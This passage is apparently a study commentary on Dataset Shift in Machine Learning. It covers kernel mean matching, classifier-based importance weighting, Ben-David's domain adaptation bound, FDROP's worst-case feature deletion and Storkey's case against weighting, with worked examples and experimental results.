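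Dividing one estimated density by another magnifies the errors in the estimates. Suppose that at some input the test density is 0.02 and the training density is 0.01, so the correct weight is 2. If the developer estimates the training density as 0.002, the weight becomes 10. An error of only 0.008 in the density makes a training example at that input count five times as much as it should.

Estimating two whole distributions is also more work than necessary, since a weighted fit uses only one weight per training example. Chapters 8 and 9 both estimate these weights directly.

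### Kernel mean matching

Gretton and his co-authors choose weights that make the training inputs resemble the test inputs on average. They measure resemblance with a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. (In density estimation, "kernel" means the bump placed at each data point.) The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-|x-x'|^2/2\sigma^2)$, gives 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. This score equals the inner product of two lists of features, $\Phi(x)$ and $\Phi(x')$. Averaging these lists over a sample gives the sample's mean in feature space.

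The training inputs are again 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the test inputs are 2 and 3. If the only feature is $x$ itself, the test mean is 2.5. The correct weights 0, 0, 2, 2 give a weighted training mean of 2.5, but so do the weights 0, 1, 0, 3. If we add $x^2$ as a second feature, its test mean is 6.5. The correct weights reproduce this mean, but the others give 7. Among non-negative weights that average 1, only the correct ones match both means.

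A kernel is universal if its features are rich enough that two different distributions never have the same mean. The Gaussian kernel has this property when the inputs lie in a bounded region. With a universal kernel and known distributions, the weights that match the means are exactly $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$, as long as the training distribution covers the test distribution.

With finite samples, the method solves a quadratic programme:

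$$\min_\beta\ \tfrac12\beta^\top K\beta-\kappa^\top\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le\beta_i\le B,\quad \Big|\sum_i\beta_i-n_{tr}\Big|\le n_{tr}\,\epsilon.$$

$\beta_i$ is the weight of training example $i$, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between training inputs $i$ and $j$, and $\kappa_i$ is the total similarity of training input $i$ to the test inputs, multiplied by $n_{tr}/n_{te}$. $\kappa_i$ measures how crowded the test inputs are around training input $i$, and $(K\beta)_i$ measures the same for the weighted training inputs. Without the constraints, the best weights would make $(K\beta)_i$ equal to $\kappa_i$ at every training input.

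The lower limit of 0 rules out negative weights, and the upper limit $B$ stops a single example from dominating the fit. As $B$ approaches 1, the method becomes an ordinary unweighted fit. The other constraint keeps the average weight near 1, so that the weighted sample is close to a probability distribution. It allows some slack because even the true weights rarely average exactly 1 on a finite sample. Theory suggests an $\epsilon$ of the order of $B/\sqrt{n_{tr}}$.

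In the experiments, both constraints were loose. With $B=1000$, no weight reached the limit. They set $\epsilon$ to $(\sqrt n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 0.9 for 100 examples, so the average weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9.

The convergence result assumes that the true weights never exceed $B$ and that no feature vector is longer than $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true weights then bring the two sample means within

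$$\Big(1+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}\Big)\,R\,\sqrt{\frac{B^2}{n_{tr}}+\frac{1}{n_{te}}}$$

of each other. The dimension of the inputs does not appear, which is the method's main attraction. But $B$ appears squared, so if the largest weight is 10 instead of 2, the same precision requires 25 times as many training examples. The bound also concerns the true weights and does not guarantee that the programme will find weights close to them.

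Errors in individual weights may not matter. A further result assumes covariate shift and a loss that is linear in the features. Under these assumptions, the weighted training loss is close to the test loss if the weighted training mean of the features is close to their test mean. Uneven weights still reduce precision, because they lower the effective sample size.

### What chapter 8's experiments found

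In chapter 6's example, which fits a line to a cubic curve, kernel mean matching had a lower average error over 100 trials than weighting by the true density ratio.

The next experiment used 699 breast cancer cases, with nine inputs each, from a public archive at the University of California, Irvine. A support vector machine was trained to tell benign tumours from malignant ones. Its parameter $C$ controls complexity, and a small $C$ forces a smooth boundary between the classes. Gretton and his co-authors biased the training sample by one input, by several inputs together, or by the label, and averaged the results over 15 random splits. In all three cases, weighting helped by far the most when $C$ was small, bringing the error close to that of a well-chosen $C$. At $C=1$ and $C=10$, it had no consistent effect and often made the error slightly worse.

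They then ran 18 tests on 15 data sets, choosing the learner's parameters by ordinary cross-validation. Some of the results appear below, next to those for weights calculated from the true sampling probabilities, which a practitioner would not have. Classification results are error rates. Regression results are squared errors divided by the variance of the outputs, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

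| Data set | Bias depends on | Training examples after selection | Unweighted | True sampling weights | Kernel mean matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 or 9 (classification) | Inputs | 165 | 0.15 | 0.056 | 0.08 |
| Bank8FM (regression) | Inputs | 589 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.068 |
| cpu-small (regression) | Inputs | 1,674 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| California housing (regression) | Inputs | 1,591 | 0.694 | 0.684 | 0.728 |
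| Haberman (classification) | Inputs | 82 | 0.266 | 0.318 | 0.33 |
| Handwritten 6 or 8 (classification) | Label | 264 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.047 |
| Delta Ailerons (regression) | Label | 1,980 | 0.64 | 0.405 | 0.613 |

Across all 18 tests, kernel mean matching had a lower average error than no weighting in seven, a higher error in eight, and the same error in three. Many of the differences were within the noise. Students should check the chapter's commentary against its table, because the commentary lists the last data set above as one where the true weights helped and also as one where they hurt.

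These results are much less favourable than the original ones. Huang, Smola and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, reported that it beat no weighting in all 23 of their tests. Chapter 8 attributes the difference to the parameters used in those tests, which made the learners too simple. In the original test on the cpu-act data set, weighting cut the error from 10 to 1.9, which is still worse than predicting the average every time. With parameters chosen by cross-validation, the error was 0.09 without weighting and 0.10 with it. The biased samples were not identical, but tuning the learner evidently mattered far more than weighting.

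Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) conclude in the abstract of *Covariate shift and local learning by distribution matching*, an earlier title for the chapter, that weighting helps most, and most consistently, when the learner is simpler than the data might suggest. The chapter gives two reasons for using such a learner anyway: a simple model is easier to interpret, and cross-validation may not find the right complexity when there are few examples and many inputs.

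Both reasons apply to the chapter's last experiments, which used a linear classifier to detect cancer from gene activity. One data set had 102 prostate samples with 12,600 measurements each. The training set kept 85% of the normal samples and 15% of the tumours, and the rest formed the test set. Kernel mean matching cut the error from 40% to 8.3%, even though selecting samples by label violates the covariate shift assumption. The method probably worked because gene activity nearly determines whether a sample is a tumour. If gene activity determined this completely, changing the share of tumours would leave $p(y|x)$ unchanged.

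Weighting had mixed results when the training and test data came from different laboratories. For breast cancer, it cut the error from 8.6% to 5.2% in one direction and left it at 6.1% when the training and test laboratories were swapped. For prostate cancer, it cut the error from 26% to 17% in one direction but raised it from 3% to 9% in the other.

Later tests are little more encouraging. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) repeated the breast cancer experiment with label bias. At $C=1$, kernel mean matching on the original inputs lowered the error only from 53.7% to 53.2%, while matching in a learned feature space gave 41.8%. Random guessing would give 50%. The results varied widely between runs. *SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 adaptation methods on simulated and real data, tuning them without test labels. Kernel mean matching had an average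 rank of 11.74, slightly worse than the 10.66 for no adaptation. Reweighting helped mainly when the underlying classifier was linear, which agrees with chapter 8.

### Weights from a classifier

In chapter 9, Steffen Bickel, Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer turn the estimation of weights into a classification problem. They pool the training and test inputs, label each one by its origin, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. By Bayes' rule,

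$$w(x)=\frac{p(x|\text{test})}{p(x|\text{train})}=\frac{p(\text{test}|x)}{p(\text{train}|x)}\times\frac{p(\text{train})}{p(\text{test})}.$$

The density of the pooled inputs appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The first ratio on the right comes from the classifier, and the second is $n_{tr}/n_{te}$.

To check this on the toy spam filter, suppose there are 1,000 training messages, of which 350 contain "prize", and 500 test messages, of which 100 do. The odds that a message with the word is from the test set are 100 to 350. Multiplying by $1000/500$ gives a weight of 0.57, which equals the ratio of the two frequencies, 20% to 35%. For messages without the word, the odds are 400 to 650 and the weight is 1.23.

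Estimating the weights with a classifier tends to be easier than density estimation because the classifier can ignore anything distributed alike in the training and test data, while a density estimator would have to model it twice. Bickel notes in his doctoral thesis, *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (2009), that Prentice and Pyke used a similar formula in 1979 to estimate risks from medical case-control studies.

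With logistic regression as the classifier, $p(\text{train}|x)=1/(1+e^{-v^\top x})$ and the weight is $\frac{n_{tr}}{n_{te}}e^{-v^\top x}$. This assumes the log of the weight is linear in the inputs. It isn't linear in chapter 6's example, because the two input distributions have different spreads, so the classifier would need $x^2$ as an extra input or a suitable kernel.

### Combining the two steps

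A developer can stop there and fit any model that accepts weights. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer argue that this two-step procedure is an approximation, because the best parameters of the two models depend on each other. They instead minimise a single function of $v$ and the spam classifier's parameters $\theta$:

$$\sum_{\text{train}}\frac{n_{tr}}{n_{te}}e^{-v^\top x_i}\,l(y_i\theta^\top x_i)+\sum_{\text{all}}l_v(t_iv^\top x_i)+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2s_\theta^2}+\frac{\|v\|^2}{2s_v^2}.$$

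The first sum is the weighted loss on the labels. The second is the loss from confusing training inputs ($t_i=1$) with test inputs ($t_i=-1$). The last two terms penalise large parameters. Shrinking $v$ makes the weights more even, so $s_v$ controls how even the weights are, as Shimodaira's exponent $\lambda$ does.

The chapter should be more cautious about the fact that the labels can influence the weights. Under covariate shift the true weights depend only on the inputs, but here the first sum falls if $v$ changes to give less weight to examples that the spam classifier gets wrong. The second sum limits this effect but does not remove it.

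A convex function has no local minimum that is worse than the global one, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a poor solution. The joint function is convex if $l_v$ is convex and the label loss satisfies

$$l\,l''-(l')^2\ge0.$$

Exponential loss, $l(z)=e^{-z}$, meets this condition exactly, since $e^{-z}e^{-z}-(e^{-z})^2=0$. Logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, fails it because at $z=0$ the expression is $0.693\times0.25-0.25\approx-0.08$. Hinge loss (used by support vector machines) and squared loss also fail. The two-step version gives up some theoretical unity for easier computation, since each step is convex for any convex loss, including all four of these.

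### Spam, research papers and land mines

Chapter 9 compares methods by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. All three of its experiments used data with real differences between training and test, whereas most of those in chapter 8 used artificially biased samples.

| | Spam | Research papers | Land mines |
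|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 1,000 emails from mixed sources | 812 papers from before 1996 | One minefield, about 500 examples |
| Test data | Nine people's inboxes | 1,285 later papers | Another minefield |
| Unlabelled test inputs used | 32 to 2,048 | 32 to 1,024 | 32 to 512 |
| AUC without weighting | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.64 |
| Joint method | Cut the shortfall from a perfect AUC by up to 30% | Cut it by 15% | Raised AUC by a few thousandths |
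| Kernel mean matching | Similar to the joint method | Far worse than no weighting | Similar to the best joint method |

The proportional gains on text are small in absolute terms. For spam, a 30% cut in the shortfall from a perfect AUC of 1 raises the AUC from 0.994 to about 0.996. Classifiers weighted using density estimates did not beat the unweighted classifier there.

The task in the paper experiment was to separate machine learning papers from networking papers, using 40,000 distinct words. Chapter 9 does not explain why kernel mean matching failed on this task. The choice of kernel may have contributed, since both text experiments used a linear kernel, which compares only the average frequency of each word.

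The land mine data had nine inputs derived from radar images, and the results cover 808 pairs of minefields. The joint method did better with exponential loss than with logistic loss, and the chapter suggests that the logistic version got stuck in poor local minima. Bickel's thesis makes this less likely, because it adds a two-step version with exponential loss that also beat both logistic versions, and the two-step logistic version is convex, so it has no poor local minima. The loss itself may have made the difference. Neither publication includes an unweighted classifier with exponential loss, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from weighting.

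Bickel also found that the two-step versions performed almost as well as the joint ones. For spam with exponential loss, the joint version's advantage was small but statistically significant with 512 or more test emails. He concluded that the two-step version may sometimes be the most useful in practice.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Kernel mean matching | Classifier, two steps | Classifier, joint |
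|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the weights | They have an upper limit, and the kernel is universal | The classifier can express them | The classifier can express them |
| Tuning | No standard held-out score | Cross-validation | Difficult, because the two models affect each other |
| Computation | One unknown per training example | One extra classifier | Both classifiers at once |
| Models that can use the weights | Any that accepts weights | Any that accepts weights | Only the one in the joint function |

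The biggest practical difference is in tuning. A developer can test a training-versus-test classifier on held-out inputs, because the developer knows which set each input came from. Kernel mean matching can't be tested this way, because it produces weights only for the training examples it was given. Chapter 8 uses the learner's kernel size, or the median distance between training inputs, and calls the best choice an open question. Bickel proposed a solution by showing that kernel mean matching is approximately a support vector machine that separates training inputs from the average of the test inputs. That machine's decision function can score held-out inputs. But for his own comparisons, he tuned every method on labelled data from a related source, such as an additional inbox, which many developers will not have.

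Kernel mean matching also takes a lot of computation and memory when the training set is large. With 10,000 training examples, the matrix $K$ has 100 million entries. A developer who recalculates the weights within each part of a ten-fold cross-validation, as chapter 8 suggests for reducing bias, must solve 21 quadratic programmes.

Both methods require training inputs that cover the test inputs. If they don't, kernel mean matching still returns the weights that bring the means as close as the constraints allow, so the developer should check how far apart the means remain. The problem is easier to see with a classifier, because it separates training from test inputs almost perfectly. But a classifier can also separate them by an irrelevant detail, such as the date in an email's header. The training weights then shrink towards zero, even if the rest of the messages overlap.

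Near-perfect separation also makes the weights unstable. If the classifier gives a training input a 99% chance of being from the test set, the odds are 99, but at 99.9% they are 999, so a small error in the probability changes the weight tenfold.

More training data cannot make up for a shortage of test inputs. With 32 test inputs, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, chapter 8's bound on the distance between the means stays above 0.65 however much training data there is. With a Gaussian kernel, that distance can never exceed 1.41 anyway. In Bickel's land mine experiment, when there were only 32 or 64 test inputs, the logistic versions did not do significantly better than the unweighted classifier. Ben-David raises a more fundamental objection to relying on finite samples.

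Researchers still use both approaches. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls kernel mean matching the most prominent method based on matching averages, and lists it alongside classifiers and methods that fit the ratio by minimising a measure of error. *Transfer Learning Through Conditional Quantile Matching* (2026) uses chapter 8's quadratic programme with the same two constraints, and *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) adapts the method to value data sets for the later stages of training an AI model. *KMM-CP* (2026) describes the classifier as a common strategy but uses kernel mean matching, because a classifier's weights depend on well-calibrated probabilities and vary too much when the training and test inputs barely overlap. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) points out that classifiers can estimate ratios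 with no upper limit, whereas most classical methods assume a limit. Its own method estimates $w/(\alpha w+1-\alpha)$, which cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

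## Stable features and worst-case changes as alternatives to weighting

Importance weighting keeps the inputs as recorded and changes how much each training example counts. Corfield and Ben-David ask whether a different description of the same data would let patterns found in training hold at test time. The method in Chapter 10 keeps the original description and trains a classifier to withstand the most damaging change of one particular kind.

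### Corfield on which regularities carry over

Philosophers use "projection" to mean extending an observed regularity to new times and places. Corfield's *Projection and Projectability* shows why this is difficult, using a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman devised in the 1950s. Suppose every emerald seen so far is green. Let $t$ be a future date, and call a thing "grue" if it is observed before $t$ and green, or not observed before $t$ and blue. Every emerald seen so far is then grue as well as green. The same observations support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds first seen after $t$ will be green and the second that they will be blue.

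In machine learning terms, both hypotheses have zero training error, and more data from before $t$ cannot separate them. We cannot reject "grue" as too complicated just because its definition mentions a date, since a person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before $t$ and green afterwards) would need a date to define "green". Goodman concluded that we trust "green" because colour words have a record of successful predictions.

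Corfield thinks the problem goes beyond vocabulary. He defines an "emeraphire" as an emerald if someone observes it before $t$ and a sapphire otherwise. "All emeraphires are grue" uses invented words, yet he takes it to be true. Generalisations in ordinary words can also mislead. Every leaf we see from May to July may be green, but we don't expect the same in November. We know enough mineralogy and optics to rule out a link between an emerald's colour and the date of its discovery, and enough about trees to expect one between a leaf's colour and the date. Corfield ties this background knowledge to causes, which can be represented with graphs like Storkey's.

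The same knowledge guides the choice of inputs, which can remove or create a shift. In Corfield's example, the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images of handwritten digits but in only 20% of the test images. If the pixel has nothing to do with which digit someone wrote, the developer can drop it and the shift disappears. Justifying this requires knowing what the input represents. Corfield points out that we would be much less confident about dropping the same column of figures if it had a meaningless name.

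Adding an input can also help, as with the bank's interview scores. If the retailer who buys parts from two factories records which factory made each part, the breakage rates at a given thickness stay at 2% for A and 10% for B, and only the mix of inputs changes, so what was a change in $p(y|x)$ becomes covariate shift. Whether a problem counts as covariate shift therefore depends partly on which columns are in the data, which is a good reason to review them before choosing a method.

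Corfield offers no procedure for finding the right description. He lists kinds of background knowledge that researchers had already built into algorithms, such as the expectation that rotating an image slightly won't change which digit it shows. He would like general methods that learn such knowledge from data, because coding it by hand for each application takes too much work.

### Measuring the gap between two distributions

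One method on Corfield's list, structural correspondence learning, labels the parts of speech in medical articles using labelled examples from the *Wall Street Journal*. The vocabulary differs, but a word that comes after "a" and before "required by" is probably a noun in both. The method picks common words like these as pivots, describes every other word by its correlations with them, and trains a linear classifier on the newspaper text. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, presents his error bound as the theory behind this approach of finding a description in which the two tasks look similar and a classifier can still do well on the training task.

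In chapter 5 of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Ben-David first sorts learning problems by what the learner has and what it is for.

| Problem | Data available | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | The same kind of data for every task | Do better on all the tasks than by learning each one separately |
| Inductive transfer | Data from other tasks, and some information about a target task | Do better on the target task |
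| Domain adaptation | As for inductive transfer, but with no labels for the target task | Beat both "always predict 0" and "always predict 1" on the target task |

Ben-David also distinguishes conservative learners from adaptive ones. A conservative learner picks the classifier that works best on the training task and uses unlabelled test inputs only to judge how far to trust it. An adaptive learner uses the test inputs to help pick the classifier, as importance weighting does. Ben-David analyses conservative learners because he thinks adaptive ones are unreliable without strong assumptions, even under covariate shift. He later described the resulting guarantees as answering the question "When is domain adaptation not needed?"

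Any such guarantee depends on how different the two distributions are. A standard measure is the $L_1$ distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Under covariate shift, a classifier's test error exceeds its training error by at most half this distance. But the $L_1$ distance counts differences that don't matter, and a developer cannot reliably estimate it from finite samples. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the hundredth decimal digit is odd in all the training inputs and even in all the test inputs. The $L_1$ distance is 2, its maximum, although the change would not affect any practical classifier.

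Ben-David therefore counts only differences that a chosen class of classifiers can pick up:

$$d_{\mathcal A}(P,Q)=2\sup_{A\in\mathcal A}|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $\mathcal A$ contains the sets of inputs that a classifier in the class could mark. In the toy spam filter, the word "prize" occurs in 35% of training messages and 20% of test messages, so the distance is $2\times0.15=0.3$.

This distance also measures how well a classifier in $\mathcal A$ can tell training inputs from test inputs. If the two are mixed in equal numbers and the best such classifier has error rate $e$, the distance is $2-4e$. For the toy filter, the best classifier guesses "training" for messages that contain the word and "test" for the rest. It is wrong 42.5% of the time, which again gives a distance of 0.3. Chapter 9 uses such a classifier to obtain weights. The version of the formula in definition 5.7 lacks a factor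 of 2 and would give 0.15.

Developers can estimate this distance from samples if the class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with nine input features have VC dimension 10. For these, the chapter's formula shows that about 48,000 points from each distribution are enough to estimate the distance to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, so smaller samples may be enough in practice.

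### The bound on test error

Let $H$ be the class of classifiers under consideration. Ben-David proves that every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Er}_{te}(h)\le \mathrm{Er}_{tr}(h)+\lambda+\tfrac12 d_{\Delta(H)}(p_{tr}(x),p_{te}(x)).$$

The first term on the right is the training error. The last is half the distance between the input distributions, where $\Delta(H)$ contains every set of inputs on which two classifiers in $H$ disagree. The middle term is the lowest total error that any one classifier achieves on both tasks:

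$$\lambda=\min_{h\in H}\,[\mathrm{Er}_{tr}(h)+\mathrm{Er}_{te}(h)].$$

The chapter's definition 5.9 mistakenly adds the test error to itself, but its later discussion and the 2012 slides have the correct version. A large $\lambda$ means that no classifier in the class does well on both tasks.

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves this minimum.

1. On test inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree.
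2. They disagree on test inputs at most $\tfrac12 d_{\Delta(H)}$ more often than on training inputs.
3. Where they disagree on a training input, one of them must be wrong, so they disagree there no more often than the sum of their training errors.

Adding these up gives the bound. Nothing in the argument assumes covariate shift.

The toy filter shows how loose the result can be. If the filter marks a message as spam whenever it contains "prize", its training error is 25%. In the covariate shift example, its test error is about 27%. No other rule based on this word has a lower sum of training and test error, so $\lambda$ is about 0.52. The bound is then $0.25+0.52+0.15=0.92$, more than three times the actual test error. Because the filter is the best classifier in its class, $\lambda$ already includes the test error that the bound is supposed to limit.

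The bound is more useful if the developer has reason to believe that some classifier does well on both tasks. With $\lambda$ at 0.02, a training error of 5% and a distance of 0.3, the test error is at most 22%. Ben-David says that a learner can reliably estimate the bound from the data available. This is true of the training error and the distance, but $\lambda$ depends on test labels, so the belief that it is small has to come from outside the data.

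Corfield uses a simple case to show that finding a description that makes the input distributions match isn't enough. A map that sends every input to a single point matches them perfectly but destroys all the information. For the toy filter, this map reduces the distance to 0 and leaves only two classifiers, "always spam" and "always legitimate". The better one, "always legitimate", is wrong on 50% of training mail and 42% of test mail, so $\lambda$ is 0.92 and the bound exceeds 100%. Corfield therefore also wants inputs that land on the same point to have similar values of $p(y|x)$, and some limit on which maps the learner may use.

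The single-point map also violates the covariate shift assumption. Before the map, the chance of spam given the input was the same in training and test. Afterwards, the input contains no information, so this chance equals the share of spam, which falls from 50% in training to 42% in test. Ben-David accepts that a new description can violate the assumption to bring the input distributions closer together.

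Matching can fail even if the classifier has no training errors. In the earlier example, the training numbers have odd hundredth digits and the test numbers have even ones. If the label is 1 for odd and 0 for even, a classifier that always predicts 1 is right on every training input and wrong on every test input. The relation between input and label is the same in both sets, and the distance is practically zero for classifiers that split the numbers at a threshold. Here $\lambda$ is 1, so the bound correctly allows for total failure, but the developer would have no warning without test labels.

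Deep learning researchers later built this approach into training. Their networks learn features that predict the training labels but don't let a second classifier tell training inputs from test inputs. Without test labels, the researchers can't measure $\lambda$ either.

### A game against an adversary

A classifier that relies heavily on a few features will fail if those features disappear, as when spammers stop using a word or a pixel in a camera dies. In chapter 10 of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, Amir Globerson and his co-authors assume that the developer can't predict which features will disappear, and that they may not disappear at random. They model the problem as a game in which the developer chooses the weights $w$ of a linear classifier, and then an adversary who knows $w$ deletes $K$ features from each example by setting them to zero. The adversary can delete different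 features from different examples.

With labels $y=\pm1$, the margin of an example is $y\,w\cdot x$, which is positive if the classifier is right. A support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, plus a penalty on large weights. The chapter replaces it with the worst-case hinge loss:

$$h_{wc}(w,yx)=\max_{\alpha}\ \max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_j y\,w_jx_j(1-\alpha_j)\Big),\qquad \alpha_j\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_j\alpha_j=K.$$

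Here $\alpha_j=1$ means the adversary deletes feature $j$. Each feature contributes $y\,w_jx_j$ to the margin. The table gives made-up contributions for a spam message under two classifiers, with $K=1$.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| "winner" | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| "claim" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "meeting" | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Margin | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Margin after the worst deletion | 0.4 | 0.9 |
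| Worst-case hinge loss | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Both classifiers have an ordinary hinge loss of 0, but B does better against the adversary because it spreads its weight more evenly. Deleting a feature subtracts its contribution from the margin, so the adversary does the most damage by deleting the features with the $K$ largest contributions. It does not delete "meeting", since that word already counts against the right answer. (The chapter says this choice minimises the loss, but it should say maximises.) Sorting the contributions is enough to find the worst deletion, which avoids searching through the more than $10^{79}$ ways to delete 50 pixels from an image of 784.

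The developer still has to minimise a quantity that the adversary is maximising. The chapter gets round this by rewriting the adversary's problem as a minimisation. For one example, the sum of the $K$ largest contributions equals the smallest value of

$$Kz+\sum_j v_j\qquad\text{subject to}\quad z+v_j\ge y\,w_jx_j,\quad v_j\ge0.$$

The variable $z$ acts as a cut-off, and $v_j$ is the amount by which a contribution exceeds it. For classifier A with $K=2$, setting $z=0.5$ makes $v$ equal to 0.7 for "prize" and 0 for the other words. The total is $2\times0.5+0.7=1.7$, which equals $1.2+0.5$. Both players' problems then combine into one:

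$$\min\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\xi_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i+Kz_i+\sum_j v_{ij},\quad \xi_i\ge0,$$

together with the constraints on $z$ and $v$ for every example. $C$ sets the importance of the losses relative to the penalty. This is a convex quadratic programme, which standard solvers can handle if it is small enough.

It has one variable $v_{ij}$ for each feature of each example, which makes 828 million in the chapter's spam experiment. For large problems, the chapter therefore works with $w$ directly:

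1. Delete the $K$ largest contributions from each training example under the current weights.
2. Compute the total loss and its slope. Because the loss is convex, the plane with this value and slope never lies above it.
3. Find the weights that minimise the penalty plus $C$ times the highest of the planes found so far, or zero if that is higher.
4. Repeat until the true objective is close enough to this lower bound.

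Each step takes time and memory proportional to the size of the data, and the procedure needed a few hundred steps at most.

### Results on digits and spam

The digit experiments used twelve pairs of handwritten digits that an ordinary support vector machine had trouble separating, such as 4 and 9. Each classifier was trained on 50 undamaged images of each digit and tested on 300 images with up to 150 of their 784 pixels deleted at random. Over 20 repetitions, the error of the chapter's method, FDROP, rose less than the ordinary machine's as more pixels were deleted. Deleting 50 of the pixels that the adversary chose during training made a 5 look like a 3 and a 9 look like a 7.

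Globerson and his co-authors gave FDROP an advantage by choosing $K$ using 200 labelled images with the same amount of damage as the test images. They tuned the ordinary machine on the same 200 images, so the comparison is fair, but a developer may not know how much damage to expect. FDROP's error in telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing fell as $K$ rose to 25. The best $K$ is lower than the number of missing pixels because random deletion does less harm than an adversary would.

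The spam experiment used 4,000 training emails from one inbox and 7,500 test emails from three others, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words. Nothing was deleted from the test emails.

| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| FDROP with $K=14$ | 86.63% | 94.03% |

FDROP made 41% fewer errors. This is a large gain on a real shift, and it required no unlabelled test emails, though the experimenters chose $K$ and $C$ on a separate tuning set. But the result comes from only one data set, and the chapter doesn't compare FDROP with importance weighting. The result also doesn't establish that missing words caused the ordinary machine's errors, because spreading the weight over more words could help against many kinds of change.

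A later experiment casts doubt on the need to train against worst-case deletions. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, trained classifiers to minimise the average loss over random deletions instead. They used all 60,000 training images from the same digit collection and blanked out random pixels in the test images. With logistic loss, their method beat FDROP at every level of deletion, and FDROP's gain over an ordinary support vector machine was fairly modest. Random blanking favours a method designed for the average case, so the result doesn't settle which method is better against someone trying to evade the classifier.

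A worst-case method protects only against the changes its designer had in mind. Chapter 10 acknowledges that spammers also misspell words and add innocent ones, which its adversary cannot do. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) contrasts FDROP with a robust support vector machine whose adversary can move an input anywhere within a small ball around it. Adversarial training of neural networks uses this idea of small worst-case changes. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) gives conditions under which the trained classifier still relies on features that aren't robust.

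### Why deletion is not covariate shift

The book places chapter 10 under "Algorithms for Covariate Shift", but deleting features can change $p(y|x)$ for the $x$ that the classifier observes. In the toy filter's training data, 31% of messages without the word "prize" are spam. If something deletes the word from half of the messages that contain it, whether they are spam or not, those messages join the group without it and raise that group's share of spam to 42%. The filter's old probability for the group is then too low.

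*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gives a medical example. A healthcare provider's records listed only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 as vaccinated, although the true rate in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly, and "not recorded as vaccinated" would mean something different from before. The paper proves that a classifier which ignores such a change can do worse than one that always predicts the average.

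They also prove that adding an indicator of which values are missing reduces the problem to covariate shift, as long as values go missing at random or for reasons that depend only on fully recorded inputs. As with the two factories, the added column turns a change in $p(y|x)$ into a change in the inputs alone. This would not work against chapter 10's adversary, because what it deletes depends on the label.

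## Whether weighting matters when the model is flexible

Kanamori, Shimodaira and Sugiyama weight the training examples to correct for misspecified models, but Storkey thinks a misspecified model is a reason to use a different model. This is the sharpest disagreement in the book, and later work has settled only parts of it.

### Storkey's case against weighting

Storkey argues that a change in $p(x)$ should not affect a correct model's predictions, as in his smoking example. He accepts that a weighted straight line can predict better than an unweighted one, but he regards the two lines as different models of the data as a whole, not two ways of fitting one model. The weighted line only has to fit the region where the test inputs lie, while the unweighted line has to fit all the training data.

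For the same four training points on $y=x^2$, with test inputs 2 and 3, the ordinary line is $y=3x-1$ and the weighted line is $y=5x-6$. Suppose the model can instead use one line for inputs below 1.5 and another for inputs above. Without weights, it fits $y=x$ on the left and $y=5x-6$ on the right, so its test predictions match the weighted line's. The left-hand line never affects a test prediction, so fitting it wasted computation. Storkey concludes that weighting can save computation but has no fundamental advantage for modelling.

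He considers one exception, where someone knows what form the relation takes for the test inputs but very little about the rest of the training data, which other sources may have contaminated. Concentrating on the test region is then probably sound, but he would still rather separate the sources, because the other sources may have contaminated the test region too.

Storkey's argument doesn't account for the extra error that noise can cause in a flexible model. Suppose the outputs have noise with variance 4. The right-hand line passes through two noisy points and has an expected test error of 4, the same as the weighted line. The ordinary line's error is 3, so with this little data it does better than both, even though its model is wrong.

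### Gaussian processes and support vector machines

Storkey's preferred flexible model is a Gaussian process, because it has a property called Kolmogorov consistency. Suppose someone adds an input $x_*$ without its output. The model has to average over every value that the output $y_*$ might take:

$$\int p(y,y_*|x,x_*,D)\,dy_*=p(y|x,D),$$

where $D$ is the labelled training data. The extra input drops out, so no number of unlabelled test inputs would change a prediction. Reducing the weight of a labelled example would only make the model less certain, according to Storkey, since it would discard information.

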